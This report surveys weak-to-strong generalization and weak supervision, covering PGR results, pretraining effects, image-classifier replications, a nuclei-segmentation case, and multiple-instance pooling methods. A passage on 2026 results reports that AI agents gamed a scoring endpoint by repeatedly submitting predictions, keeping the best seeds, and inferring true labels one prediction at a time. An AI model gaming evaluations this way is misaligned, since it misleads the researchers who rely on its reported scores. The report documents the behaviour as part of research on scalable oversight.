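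Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling. This fits the explanation that smaller steps help by preventing a drop in performance gap recovered (PGR), because PGR did not drop in those settings as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

More pretraining on relevant text improved results for reward modeling. The researchers trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. But some of the candidate answers came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have contained information that a weak supervisor could not have provided.

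### Overfitting to the teacher

With unlimited data, a student with enough capacity that trained only to match its teacher would reproduce the teacher's errors too and recover none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero). Plain fine-tuning therefore works only because training stops before that point. Burns and colleagues saw this decline begin in reward modeling when the gap between the models was wide. The student's accuracy on ground truth rose at first, then fell well before the first pass through the data ended.

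Ordinary overfitting happens when a model memorizes particular training examples, usually over many passes through the data. Here the student had seen each example at most once, so it must have been learning something general about how the teacher makes mistakes.

Stopping training early would help, but choosing the best point requires ground truth, which the student is not supposed to have. The researchers call this cheating and report it only to show how much overfitting hurts performance. Stopping by ground truth raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 over stopping when agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples is highest, which needs no ground truth. With the confidence loss, the advantage of stopping by ground truth instead of weak labels shrank from about 15 points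 to about 5 on language tasks with wide gaps between student and supervisor.

### How much comes from pretraining

If weak labels mainly pick out something the student has already learned, the right answer should be easy to find inside the student's network. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on ground truth reached 72% accuracy on the large model before any fine-tuning, while full fine-tuning on ground truth reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained on ground truth reached 78%. So fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, although many of the labels were wrong.

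Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied the amount of pretraining. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They trained each snapshot on labels from a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, to predict which chatbot answers people would find more helpful or harmless. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not become more accurate than the smaller model. Later ones did, and accuracy eventually levelled off.

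This is good evidence that pretraining matters, but the experiment's design made the result hard to avoid. Yao and colleagues froze the student and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the student could draw only on its pretraining. They also found that the accuracy of a linear probe on each snapshot closely predicted the student's success, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. But the student was itself a linear classifier on the same frozen network, so the two measurements are nearly the same.

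Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in which each model is an arrow of length one in a space with very many dimensions, and the true answers depend on the direction of one particular arrow. A randomly chosen arrow is almost perpendicular to the true one. Adapting an earlier result, they show that a student starting from a random arrow learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even when every label is correct. They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, training on weak labels keeps the student in a region around the true arrow, and its expected error has an upper limit that depends partly on the teacher's bias.

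The proof guarantees that the student's error is lower than the teacher's only if the teacher's own arrow lies outside that region. For three example networks, the region the proof guarantees extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, although in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away. The simulations also reproduced the decline from overfitting, with the student's error drifting back towards the teacher's after long training.

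Yao and colleagues limit their claim to language models and acknowledge theoretical work in which students beat their teachers without pretraining. Noisy Student is a practical example, though its student also had ground-truth labels.

### Two ways the stand-in may mislead

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between their experiments and the problem they care about, and both could make the results look too good.

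One difference between these experiments and humans supervising future models is imitation saliency, or how easily a model can learn to copy its supervisor's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict what a person would answer instead of the correct answer, since this would fit the labels about equally well or better. The large models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes, and larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did. A model may copy its supervisor's errors much more easily when the supervisor is human.

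The other concern is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained questions and answers similar to those in the test datasets, written by people who knew the answers. The weak labels then only had to bring out a skill that people had demonstrated in that text. People can't demonstrate abilities beyond any human's, so those abilities may be harder to bring out. Image models can be used to test this because some of them learn from pictures alone.

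### Image classifiers

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 ImageNet photos. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so they had never seen examples of the classification task. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each network. Both students beat AlexNet by a clear margin, which shows that a student can outperform its teacher even when no human answers have leaked into its pretraining.

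Later papers repeated the experiment with other models and data. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary training on the teacher's output.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns: ImageNet, DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| Burns: ImageNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |
| Jeon: ImageNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 0.61 |
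| Guo: ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 0.62 |
| Li: clip art, CLIP, single-class labels | 67.2 | 67.0 | 74.3 | −0.03 |
| Li: clip art, CLIP, probability labels | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.3 | 0.50 |

The second and third rows use the same kinds of teacher and student on the same dataset, but their PGRs differ by almost 0.2. Differences of that size between papers may come almost entirely from training details.

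Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied teachers that label images unlike those they learned from, as when a radiologist reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained AlexNet on clean ImageNet photos and had it label corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its teacher. On three datasets where the images came from new wildlife cameras, new hospitals or later years, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) was 1.8%. The students' average ceiling was 81.2%, but they reached only 46.8%, compared with 45.6% for the teachers.

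Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student starts with the images on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it trains. It usually ends up giving the most weight to the best teacher, even though it has no ground truth labels. The average PGR rose to 19%, the highest of the methods they tried but still only about a fifth of the gap. Shifts in text did less damage. On product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, plain fine-tuning recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap, depending on the models.

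*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidence loss whose weight varies from image to image. In its headline result, a student trained on both ground truth and the teacher's labels scored 83.9%, compared with 83.5% for one trained on ground truth alone. Students trained only on the teacher's labels scored 82.5% with the adaptive loss and 82.3% with ordinary training.

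The loss is meant to rely more on the student when the student is confident, but the printed formula does the reverse. It gives the student's own answer a weight of p_w / (p_w + p_s), where p_s is the student's probability for its own top choice and p_w is its probability for the teacher's. If the student gives 90% to "merganser" and 10% to the teacher's answer, "mallard", its own answer gets a weight of 0.1. If the two agree, the weight is 0.5. Either the printed formula has an error, or the small gain comes from something other than the stated reason.

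The same paper includes students that learned CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, from the teacher's predictions alone and apparently without pretraining. One of them scored 74.7%, with a teacher at 66.9% and a ceiling of 80.4%. This doesn't establish that pretraining is unnecessary, because the teacher may have labeled the same images it trained on, as in ordinary distillation. If so, its labels were much more accurate than its test score suggests.

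Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used CLIP as the student on six styles of image, from clip art to quick sketches, with 345 categories. A linear classifier trained on single-class labels did worse than its teacher in five of the six styles. When it was trained on the teacher's full probabilities, it no longer fell below the teacher in four of those five. The confidence loss did badly where the teacher was weak. On infographics, the teacher scored 31.7% and the student trained with the confidence loss scored 18.4%, as one would expect if the student reinforced its own early mistakes.

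Li and colleagues' own method scored 73.1% on clip art, close to the ceiling. It gives each category a prototype, a point in CLIP's internal space that starts at CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a duck". Training on the weak labels then adjusts the prototypes. The prototypes already work as a classifier before this training, so CLIP's pretraining may account for much of the score. When they tried five teachers with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, the students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%, which also suggests that the teacher contributed little. On ordinary photos, the method scored 85.41%, with a teacher at 85.10% and a ceiling of 85.34%. The PGR is about 1.3, but the student scored only 0.31 points above the teacher.

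### The highest scores in 2026

The best PGR on a language task in 2026 seems to be 0.97, from a method that AI agents found. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the same problem in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

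One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, shows that the weak labels may need to contribute little. It searches the student's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two candidate responses are swapped. This search needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better". A majority vote of the weak labels decides that, and the method then uses the agreement between the direction's answers and the weak labels to choose training examples.

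The 0.97 probably overestimates what such methods can do elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune on the test set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the true label from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not anticipated these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

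The best method also worked on checking mathematics and computer code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's initial judgments were much weaker. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

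## How to tell the two apart, tested on hard cases

A tag leaves out the duck's outline, while a small model draws the outline but gets parts of it wrong. Many real datasets are harder to classify than these two examples. The two questions below can sort them, though they are this report's own and not a standard test in either literature.

- The format question: if a perfect labeler gave labels in the same format, would the deficiency remain? If so, the label is weak in form.
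- The labeler question: is the labeler less capable at the task than the student would be after training on ground truth? If so, the labeler is weak.

A perfect labeler would still tag the image "duck", and 65,535 masks would still fit that tag. If a perfect labeler drew the mask instead of the small model, it would trace the true outline and the three wrong patches would disappear. The labeler question uses the strong ceiling for comparison because a pretrained network may be unable to do the task until someone fine-tunes it.

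The answers are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Labeler at least as capable as the student's ceiling | Labeler less capable than the student's ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label has the full format | An ornithologist outlines the duck | A small model outlines the duck and part of its reflection |
| Label is weak in form | An ornithologist types "duck" | A poor classifier outputs "duck", sometimes for a goose |

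Performance gap recovered (PGR) fits only the top right cell. Computing it requires the teacher's score on the target task, and a tag has no segmentation score until someone converts it into a mask. The PGR then depends on the conversion. Suppose a student trained from tags reaches an IoU of 0.75 and its ceiling is 0.85. If the "teacher" is the rule that marks the whole photo as duck, with an IoU of 5/16, the PGR is 0.81. If it is a heat map that yields a mask with an IoU of 0.57, the PGR is 0.64, even though the tag and the student are the same.

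### Experts, novices and poor classifiers

An expert who gives only image tags is a clear case of weakly supervised learning. The labels lack detail, but the labeler is not weak, because the expert could have drawn the object's outline and typed one word instead to save time. A better expert would give the same tags, but asking this one for bounding boxes would help a great deal.

A novice who draws full masks is the opposite case, but whether the novice is a weak labeler depends on the student. Suppose the novice's masks have an IoU of 0.70. The novice is a weak labeler for a student that could reach 0.85 if trained on perfect masks, but not for a small network that would reach only 0.60 with the same training, although the novice's masks contain the same errors.

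An ornithologist who rushes through 200 outlines in an hour might also average 0.70. By the labeler question, the ornithologist is not a weak labeler, since they can do better. The distinction matters because more time, or combining several rushed outlines, would remove many of the ornithologist's slips, whereas a novice who takes the reflection for part of the duck will do so again on the next photo. It may be impossible to tell from the masks alone which of the two people drew them.

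Tags from a poor classifier fail on both counts, because they don't locate the object and some of them are wrong. The classifier and the student can be compared on tags, since any mask implies a tag (the photo has a duck if the mask marks at least one duck patch). If the classifier tags 80% of photos correctly and the masks of the student trained on ground truth imply the right tag for 95%, the classifier is a weak labeler. One could calculate a PGR for tagging, but it would not measure the quality of the outlines. A perfect classifier would correct the goose's tag but still would not show where the duck is.

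### Photo hashtags

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained classifiers to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos. They chose hashtags that match nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. If a photo had two of the chosen hashtags, each got a probability of one half in the training target. They then replaced each network's last layer and fine-tuned it on human labels for the target task. Their largest network, pretrained on 940 million photos, reached 85.4% on ImageNet. Networks of the same type trained only on ImageNet levelled off at about 79.6%.

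Hashtags make poor labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) gives the example of #repost, which has nothing to do with what is in the picture, and notes that people leave out many tags that would apply.

Whether hashtags are weak in form depends on the task. For classification, a perfect labeler who listed every relevant hashtag would leave little missing. For object detection, hashtags are weak in form because they give no locations. Mahajan and colleagues found that hashtag pretraining helped detection more under a lenient score, which accepts a box with an IoU of 0.5, than under a score that also rewards tighter boxes. At finding body joints and similar keypoints, it did worse than ImageNet pretraining, with 65.3% against 67.0%. The researchers suggest that hashtag pretraining may harm localization. The missing locations can't be the whole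 reason, though, because the ImageNet labels used for pretraining are also image-level.

On the labeler question, most people who post a photo of a cat can recognize a cat as well as any classifier. They leave out #cat because they use hashtags to make photos searchable and have no reason to list everything a photo shows. The test doesn't account for capable labelers who aren't trying to label, so for classification it puts hashtags in the same cell as the ornithologist's outline, although hashtags are far worse labels.

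The hashtags also serve a different purpose from the weak labels in the OpenAI experiments. Burns and colleagues used weak labels to direct abilities the student had already gained in pretraining to a task, whereas Mahajan and colleagues used hashtags for the pretraining itself and human labels to direct the resulting abilities. Even when they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, which scored 83.6%, they used ImageNet's human labels.

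They also tested how much label noise the method could tolerate by replacing some of the hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This noise was random, whereas a weak labeler makes systematic errors, which Burns and colleagues describe as much harder to address than uniform noise.

### Noisy Student

Noisy Student, the method that raised ImageNet accuracy from 85.0% to 88.4%, looks like weak-to-strong generalization because the student is at least as large as its teacher and ends up better. Its labels are ordinary class labels, so the answer to the format question is no. The labeler question has a different answer in different rounds. The first teacher was a network called EfficientNet-B7, and the student in every round was the larger EfficientNet-L2. Xie and colleagues report these accuracies:

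| Round | Teacher | Student | Student's network trained on ImageNet labels alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 87.6% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 88.4% | 85.5% |

In the first round, the teacher is half a point weaker than the student's network would be after training on the human labels alone, although the student's network has about seven times as many parameters (480 million against 66 million). From the second round on, the teacher is stronger than that baseline, so it is no longer a weak labeler, but the student still outperforms the teacher.

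PGR is not meaningful here. It would be 5.2 in the first round and about −0.24 in the second, even though the student improved in both. The 85.5% is not a real ceiling, because the student trained on the human labels plus about 81 million more images with pseudo-labels. A proper ceiling would need human labels for those images too.

Another of their experiments used the same network as teacher and student, with a single round of training, and the gain was still around 0.8 points for networks of all sizes. The teacher was therefore as capable as the student network trained on ground truth, yet the student outperformed it. Much of the gain seems to come from distorting the images and randomly switching off parts of the network. With a mid-sized network, the full method raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% without these disturbances on the pseudo-labeled images. So a student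 outperforming its teacher does not prove that the teacher was a weak labeler.

### A weak teacher trained on a billion masks

The hardest case is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to outline every cell nucleus in slices of rat brain without any human annotation. One slice contains more than 250,000 cells, and many nuclei overlap. The paper calls its teacher, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), weak, even though SAM is one of the best-known segmentation models. The student was an extended version of Mask R-CNN.

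They cut the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and gave SAM two of its channels, which show two stains for cell nuclei. SAM needs prompts, so they supplied a grid of 256 by 256 points per tile. SAM returned many overlapping candidate masks, which they cleaned up with fixed rules:

- If two or more masks each lie more than 80% inside a bigger mask, and together fill more than 70% of it, the bigger one is probably several nuclei merged together, and the rules discard it.
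- If more than half of a mask lies inside a larger one, the rules discard the smaller mask as a duplicate.
- The rules also discard masks over dim areas.

Overlapping nuclei are still a problem. When one nucleus partly covers another, SAM usually outlines all of the top one but only the visible part of the other. To get training examples with complete masks, Bai and colleagues copied isolated nuclei, rotated them, changed their opacity and pasted them over others. They chose nuclei that were bright, away from the edge of the tile and without dents in their outline. Both nuclei had complete masks before the pasting, so the training data included the outline of the hidden part, which the teacher never provided for real overlaps.

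The student produced separate masks for the overlapping part of a nucleus, the rest of it, and the whole. It also received six more channels than SAM did, with markers such as NeuN, which identifies neurons. Bai and colleagues show a cluster of three cells that are hard to separate using the nuclear stains alone but can be distinguished with two of the extra markers. Where one of SAM's masks had a dented outline, which suggests a hidden part, they ignored the mask in training and kept only its box. This replaced a doubtful label in the full format with a more reliable one in a weaker format.

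The student trained on 2,494 tiles from the left half of one slice. The researchers tested it on 100 random tiles from the right half, which they annotated with a semi-automatic tool. The table gives two scores: AJI+, a version of IoU for images with many objects, and panoptic quality (PQ), which combines detection and outline accuracy.

| Method | Channels | AJI+ | PQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
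| Cellpose 2.0 | 1 | 65.6% | 65.2% |
| StarDist | 1 | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| SAM with filtering (the teacher) | 2 | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Mask R-CNN trained on the teacher's masks | 2 | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| The same, with synthetic overlaps | 2 | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| Full student | 8 | 77.3% | 76.7% |

The full student beat its teacher by 1.3 points on AJI+ and 2.0 on PQ. An ordinary Mask R-CNN trained on the same filtered masks achieved most of the PQ gain but very little of the AJI+ gain. The synthetic overlaps did not help that ordinary network, although the three-output design depends on them. Removing either the three outputs or the module that weights the channels lowered each of the full student's scores by at most 0.4 points. The extra channels may explain much of the remaining gain, but the reported comparisons don't isolate their effect.

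Both halves of the slice come from the same animal, staining and scan, so this is a fair test for someone who wants to segment one particular image. It doesn't show how well the trained student would do on tissue from another laboratory. Three further slices had no human outlines, so the researchers used automatic scores instead, including the share of stained pixels that the masks cover. The full student covered more than its teacher on every slice, and slightly less than the ordinary Mask R-CNN with synthetic overlaps.

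Bai and colleagues also checked whether the student had corrected its teacher's errors, using 100 annotated tiles from the half the student trained on. They counted a nucleus as correct if its mask had an IoU above 0.7, with a looser rule for overlapping nuclei. The teacher got 19% of the nuclei wrong and the student 16% (their text gives 17%). A theorem in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gave an upper limit of 32% for the student's error, which Bai and colleagues called reasonably close to the error they measured.

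The evidence for correction is the measured drop in error, from 19% for the teacher to 16% for the student. The limit is too loose to support the claim, because it lies well above 19% and would also hold for a student much worse than its teacher. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same limit. The student disagreed with the teacher on 17% of nuclei and the teacher was wrong on 19%, so the student could be wrong on at most 36%.

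### In what sense SAM is weak

SAM is not weak in size or in training. Its versions range from 91 million to 636 million parameters (Mattjie et al., 2023, *Zero-shot performance of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2D medical imaging*), while the student's main component, a ResNet-50, has about 26 million in its standard form. SAM was trained on 1.1 billion masks from 11 million images, and almost all of these are pseudo-masks. Annotators helped make the first 10 million or so, and the model then generated the rest without them (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023, *Segment Anything*).

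But that training included no medical images, as Mattjie et al. point out. Mintun and colleagues themselves expected specialized tools to outperform SAM in their own domains, and they cite a program for analyzing biological images as an example. In the nuclei study, SAM also received less input than the student, because it takes three-channel images and was given only two of the eight channels. Even a perfect labeler might have failed on some clusters with those two channels.

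SAM is weak only in the narrow sense that it outlines these nuclei, from this input, less accurately than the student does. That probably makes it a weak labeler under the test, but nobody trained the student on ground truth, so there is no strong ceiling with which to confirm this or calculate PGR. The student would have recovered about a third of the gap if the ceiling were 80% on AJI+, and about a seventh if it were 85%.

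### What the test cannot decide

The labeler question may not have a single answer, because a labeler's capability can vary within a task. The leading microscopy models are built on SAM. One of them, CellPoseSAM, starts from SAM's pretrained weights and is trained further on 3.34 million annotated cells and nuclei. But Archit and Pape (2026), in *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, note that SAM itself gives good results when nuclei are well separated and fails on harder microscopy tasks. The same teacher could therefore be a weak labeler for crowded regions of a slice and a good one for sparse regions. We can ask the question separately for each kind of region, but only after someone has decided how to separate crowded regions from sparse ones and collected ground truth for both.

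Measured capability also depends on how people ask for the labels. Archit and Pape tried SAM 3, a later version of SAM that accepts text prompts, on fluorescence images of nuclei. The model found essentially nothing with the prompt "nucleus". On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.085 with "nuclei", 0.366 with "cell" and 0.509 with "bright spots". A researcher who had tried only the correct biological term would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

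Which model counts as the more capable labeler can depend on the score. Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with ViTDet, a detector trained on the masks in LVIS, a dataset with careful outlines. On LVIS, ViTDet had the higher average precision, the standard detection score, by 46.6 to 44.7, but human raters gave SAM's masks higher marks. The researchers think this is probably because ViTDet had learned the habits of the dataset's annotators, such as never drawing masks with holes.

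Some cases are too close to classify. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, trained a large model to rate the visual quality of videos, using the ratings of five existing models as labels. They explain in a footnote that these teachers are state of the art and weak only relative to the student. The table shows the best of them, with scores for how well each model's ranking of videos matches that of human viewers (1 is a perfect match).

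| | Familiar kinds of video | Unfamiliar kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best teacher | 0.849 | 0.574 |
| Student trained on that teacher's ratings | 0.845 | 0.582 |
| Student trained on human ratings | 0.851 | 0.577 |

The teacher trails the student trained on human ratings by 0.002 on familiar videos and 0.003 on unfamiliar ones, which is very little basis for calling it weak. The PGR would be −2 on familiar videos and about 2.7 on unfamiliar ones. Another teacher, FAST-VQA, scored 0.486 on the unfamiliar videos and is clearly weak there.

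Like PGR, the labeler question requires a student trained on ground truth, which people who rely on weak labels usually lack. People supervising a model more capable than themselves would need other evidence that they are the weak labelers, such as the model's results on problems whose answers are easy to check.

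## Multiple-instance learning: one label for many patches

A tag describes a whole photo, but a model that finds or outlines ducks has to decide about each part of it. Multiple-instance learning is the usual way to set up that problem. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) traces it to a 1997 drug-design paper by Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, who wanted to predict which molecules bind to a particular site. A molecule can take several shapes, and an experiment shows whether it binds but not which shape binds. The molecule is a bag, its shapes are the instances, and the experiment gives one label for the whole bag.

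The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. If yₖ is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the bag's label is

Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

As with photo tags, a negative label means that every instance is negative, but a positive label means only that at least one is positive. Copying a positive label onto every shape would be simple but would mark many useless shapes as good.

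### Pooling: from patch scores to a photo score

Most current methods score each instance, combine the scores into one for the bag, and compare that with the bag's label. The formula that combines the scores is called a pooling rule. Suppose a photo tagged "duck" has five patches, and the model gives them these probabilities of showing part of a duck: head 0.9, breast 0.6, tail 0.3, water 0.1 and reeds 0.1.

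| Rule | Formula | Photo score | Push on head | Push on tail | Push on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | max pₖ | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ pₖ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π (1 − pₖ) | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attention | Σ aₖpₖ | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The push is how fast the loss, −ln(photo score), falls as that patch's score rises. If the push is large, training on this photo will raise the patch's score a lot.

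Max pooling matches the standard assumption exactly, but the model learns only from the head patch in this photo. Mean pooling raises the water's score as strongly as the head's, and only photos without ducks can lower it again. It can also give a low photo score even when every patch score is correct. In the 16-patch photo from earlier, a model that scored the five duck patches 1 and the rest 0 would get a mean of 0.31, which would suggest a photo with no duck.

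In attention pooling, a small network decides how much each patch counts. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, compute the weights as

aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), with eₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

where hₖ is the list of numbers (the feature vector) that the network uses to represent patch k, and training sets w and V. The table assumes that eₖ is 2 for the head, 1 for the breast, 0 for the tail and −1 for the water and the reeds. The weights are then 0.62, 0.23, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.03, and the pushes treat them as fixed.

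Ilse and colleagues pool the feature vectors rather than the scores, then classify the result. They compared the options on two sets of tissue images. The first has 58 breast images, each cut into up to 672 patches and labeled for whether it contains cancer. The second has 100 colon images, cut into patches around cell nuclei. A colon image is positive if at least one nucleus belongs to an epithelial cell, the type in which colon cancer starts. The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

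| What the rule pools | Rule | Breast | Colon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch scores | Max | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Patch scores | Mean | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Feature vectors | Max | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Feature vectors | Mean | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Feature vectors | Attention | 74.5 | 90.4 |

The standard errors are mostly one to three points, so attention was clearly ahead on the colon images and level with the mean of the feature vectors on the breast images.

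These figures measure whole-image classification. Ilse and colleagues also show examples in which the attention weights match the true epithelial cells well, while a patch classifier marks only a few of them. But attention weights aren't patch labels. They add up to 1 in every image, so some patch gets a high weight even when there is nothing to find. Ilse and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that multiple-instance methods often disagree about individual instances.

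### Class activation maps are patch classifiers

A class activation map (CAM) seems to be a way of looking inside an ordinary image classifier after training. A few lines of algebra show that it is also a multiple-instance method with mean pooling.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, start with a network whose last convolutional layer has many units. Each unit k produces a map fₖ(x, y) of how strongly it responds at each position in the image. The network sums each map over all positions to get one number, Fₖ, and computes the score for class c as a weighted sum:

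S_c = Σₖ wₖ Fₖ = Σₖ wₖ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ fₖ(x, y)

Both operations are sums, so their order doesn't matter:

S_c = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y) ] = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ M_c(x, y)

M_c is the class activation map. Its value at each position is the output of the same linear classifier applied to that position's features, and the image's score is the sum of these values. Dividing by the number of positions only turns the sum into a mean. Training such a network on tags therefore also trains a patch classifier.

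For example, suppose one unit responds to green head feathers and has weight 4, and another responds to any feathers and has weight 1. The head patch has responses (2, 1), the body patch (0, 2) and a water patch (0, 0). Averaging the features first gives (0.67, 1), for a score of 4 × 0.67 + 1 × 1 = 3.67. Scoring the patches first gives 9, 2 and 0, which also average 3.67. The order doesn't matter here because the final classifier is linear, but it would matter with max pooling.

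The head scores 9 and the body only 2 because of how training sets the weights. In each step, a photo changes the weight of unit k in proportion to (tag − predicted probability) × Fₖ. Suppose an untrained model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of 100 duck photos and 100 goose photos. The head unit averages 0.5 in duck photos and 0 in goose photos, while the feather unit averages 1 in both. The head unit's weight then changes in proportion to 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. The feather unit's weight doesn't change, because the +50 from the ducks and −50 from the geese cancel.

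The imbalance then lasts, because once the model can separate the photos by heads alone, its predicted probabilities approach the tags and the updates shrink towards zero. The model therefore learns little more about the body, even though the body is as much a part of the duck as the head.

Zhou and colleagues expected mean pooling to cover more of the object than max pooling does, because low scores anywhere on the object lower the mean but don't affect the max. When they trained the same network both ways on ImageNet, classification errors were similar, at 35.0% with mean pooling and 35.6% with max. They counted a localization as correct if one of the model's five guesses had the right category and a good box. Localization error was 43.0% with mean pooling and 45.3% with max, a small difference in the direction they predicted. Their published maps still highlight the heads of animals such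 as hens.

Zhou and colleagues' best network reached a localization error of 37.1% on the test set, using a hand-tuned way of choosing boxes. They compare this with 34.2% for AlexNet trained on boxes, but AlexNet is an older and weaker network. GoogLeNet, the architecture they used, had an error of 26.7% when trained on boxes, so training on tags instead added about ten points to the error.

### A detector trained on tags

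Detectors trained on tags usually begin with a separate program that proposes about 2,000 boxes per photo without identifying what is in them. The photo is the bag and the proposed boxes are its instances.

*Weakly Supervised Deep Detection Networks* (Bilen and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced WSDDN, the design that most later work uses. It uses a network pretrained on ImageNet's image-level labels to extract features for each proposed box, then sends them through two parallel streams.

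1. The classification stream compares categories within a box. For each box, it produces probabilities that add up to 1 over the categories.
2. The detection stream compares boxes within a category. For "duck", it produces weights that add up to 1 over all the boxes.
3. The network multiplies the two numbers for each box and category, which gives the box's score.
4. It adds up the scores of all boxes for a category. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the loss compares it with the tag.

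Suppose a photo has three proposed boxes, around the duck's head, the whole duck and the lake. The classification stream gives them "duck" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the detection stream gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives box scores of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.03, which add up to a photo score of 0.81. The detection stream works like attention in the pooling table, but with a separate set of weights for each category.

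For fixed classification probabilities, the photo's score is highest when all the weight is on the box with the highest probability, which here is the head. So the loss leads the network to the wrong box even when the network classifies photos perfectly. Bilen and Vedaldi report that their detector's most important failure, by far, is boxing a face instead of the whole person. Their version with VGG16, a deep network from 2014, had an average precision of 95.1 (out of 100) at deciding whether a photo contains a person, but 9.4 at drawing a box around the person.

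They reduced the problem by adding a term that makes the features of boxes overlapping the top box similar to those of the top box. For VGG16, this raised the mean average precision (mAP) on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 30.4 to 34.8. mAP is the standard detection score, averaged over the categories. On this benchmark, a box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5. Three networks combined scored 39.3, compared with 31.6 for the best earlier method.

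Bilen and Vedaldi contrast WSDDN with multiple-instance learning, by which they mean an older procedure that alternates between choosing the region that looks most like the object and updating its model of the object from the chosen regions. This procedure tends to get stuck on its early choices because it trains the model on regions that the same model selected. Later researchers classify WSDDN as multiple-instance learning too, since the tag is still the only label for the whole set of boxes.

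### Turning the top box into a label

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Instance Detection Network with Online Instance Classifier Refinement*, added further classifiers to a simplified WSDDN. Their method, OICR, works as follows for a photo tagged "duck":

- Find the box with the highest "duck" score.
- Label that box "duck", along with every box whose IoU with it is above 0.5. Label the remaining boxes background.
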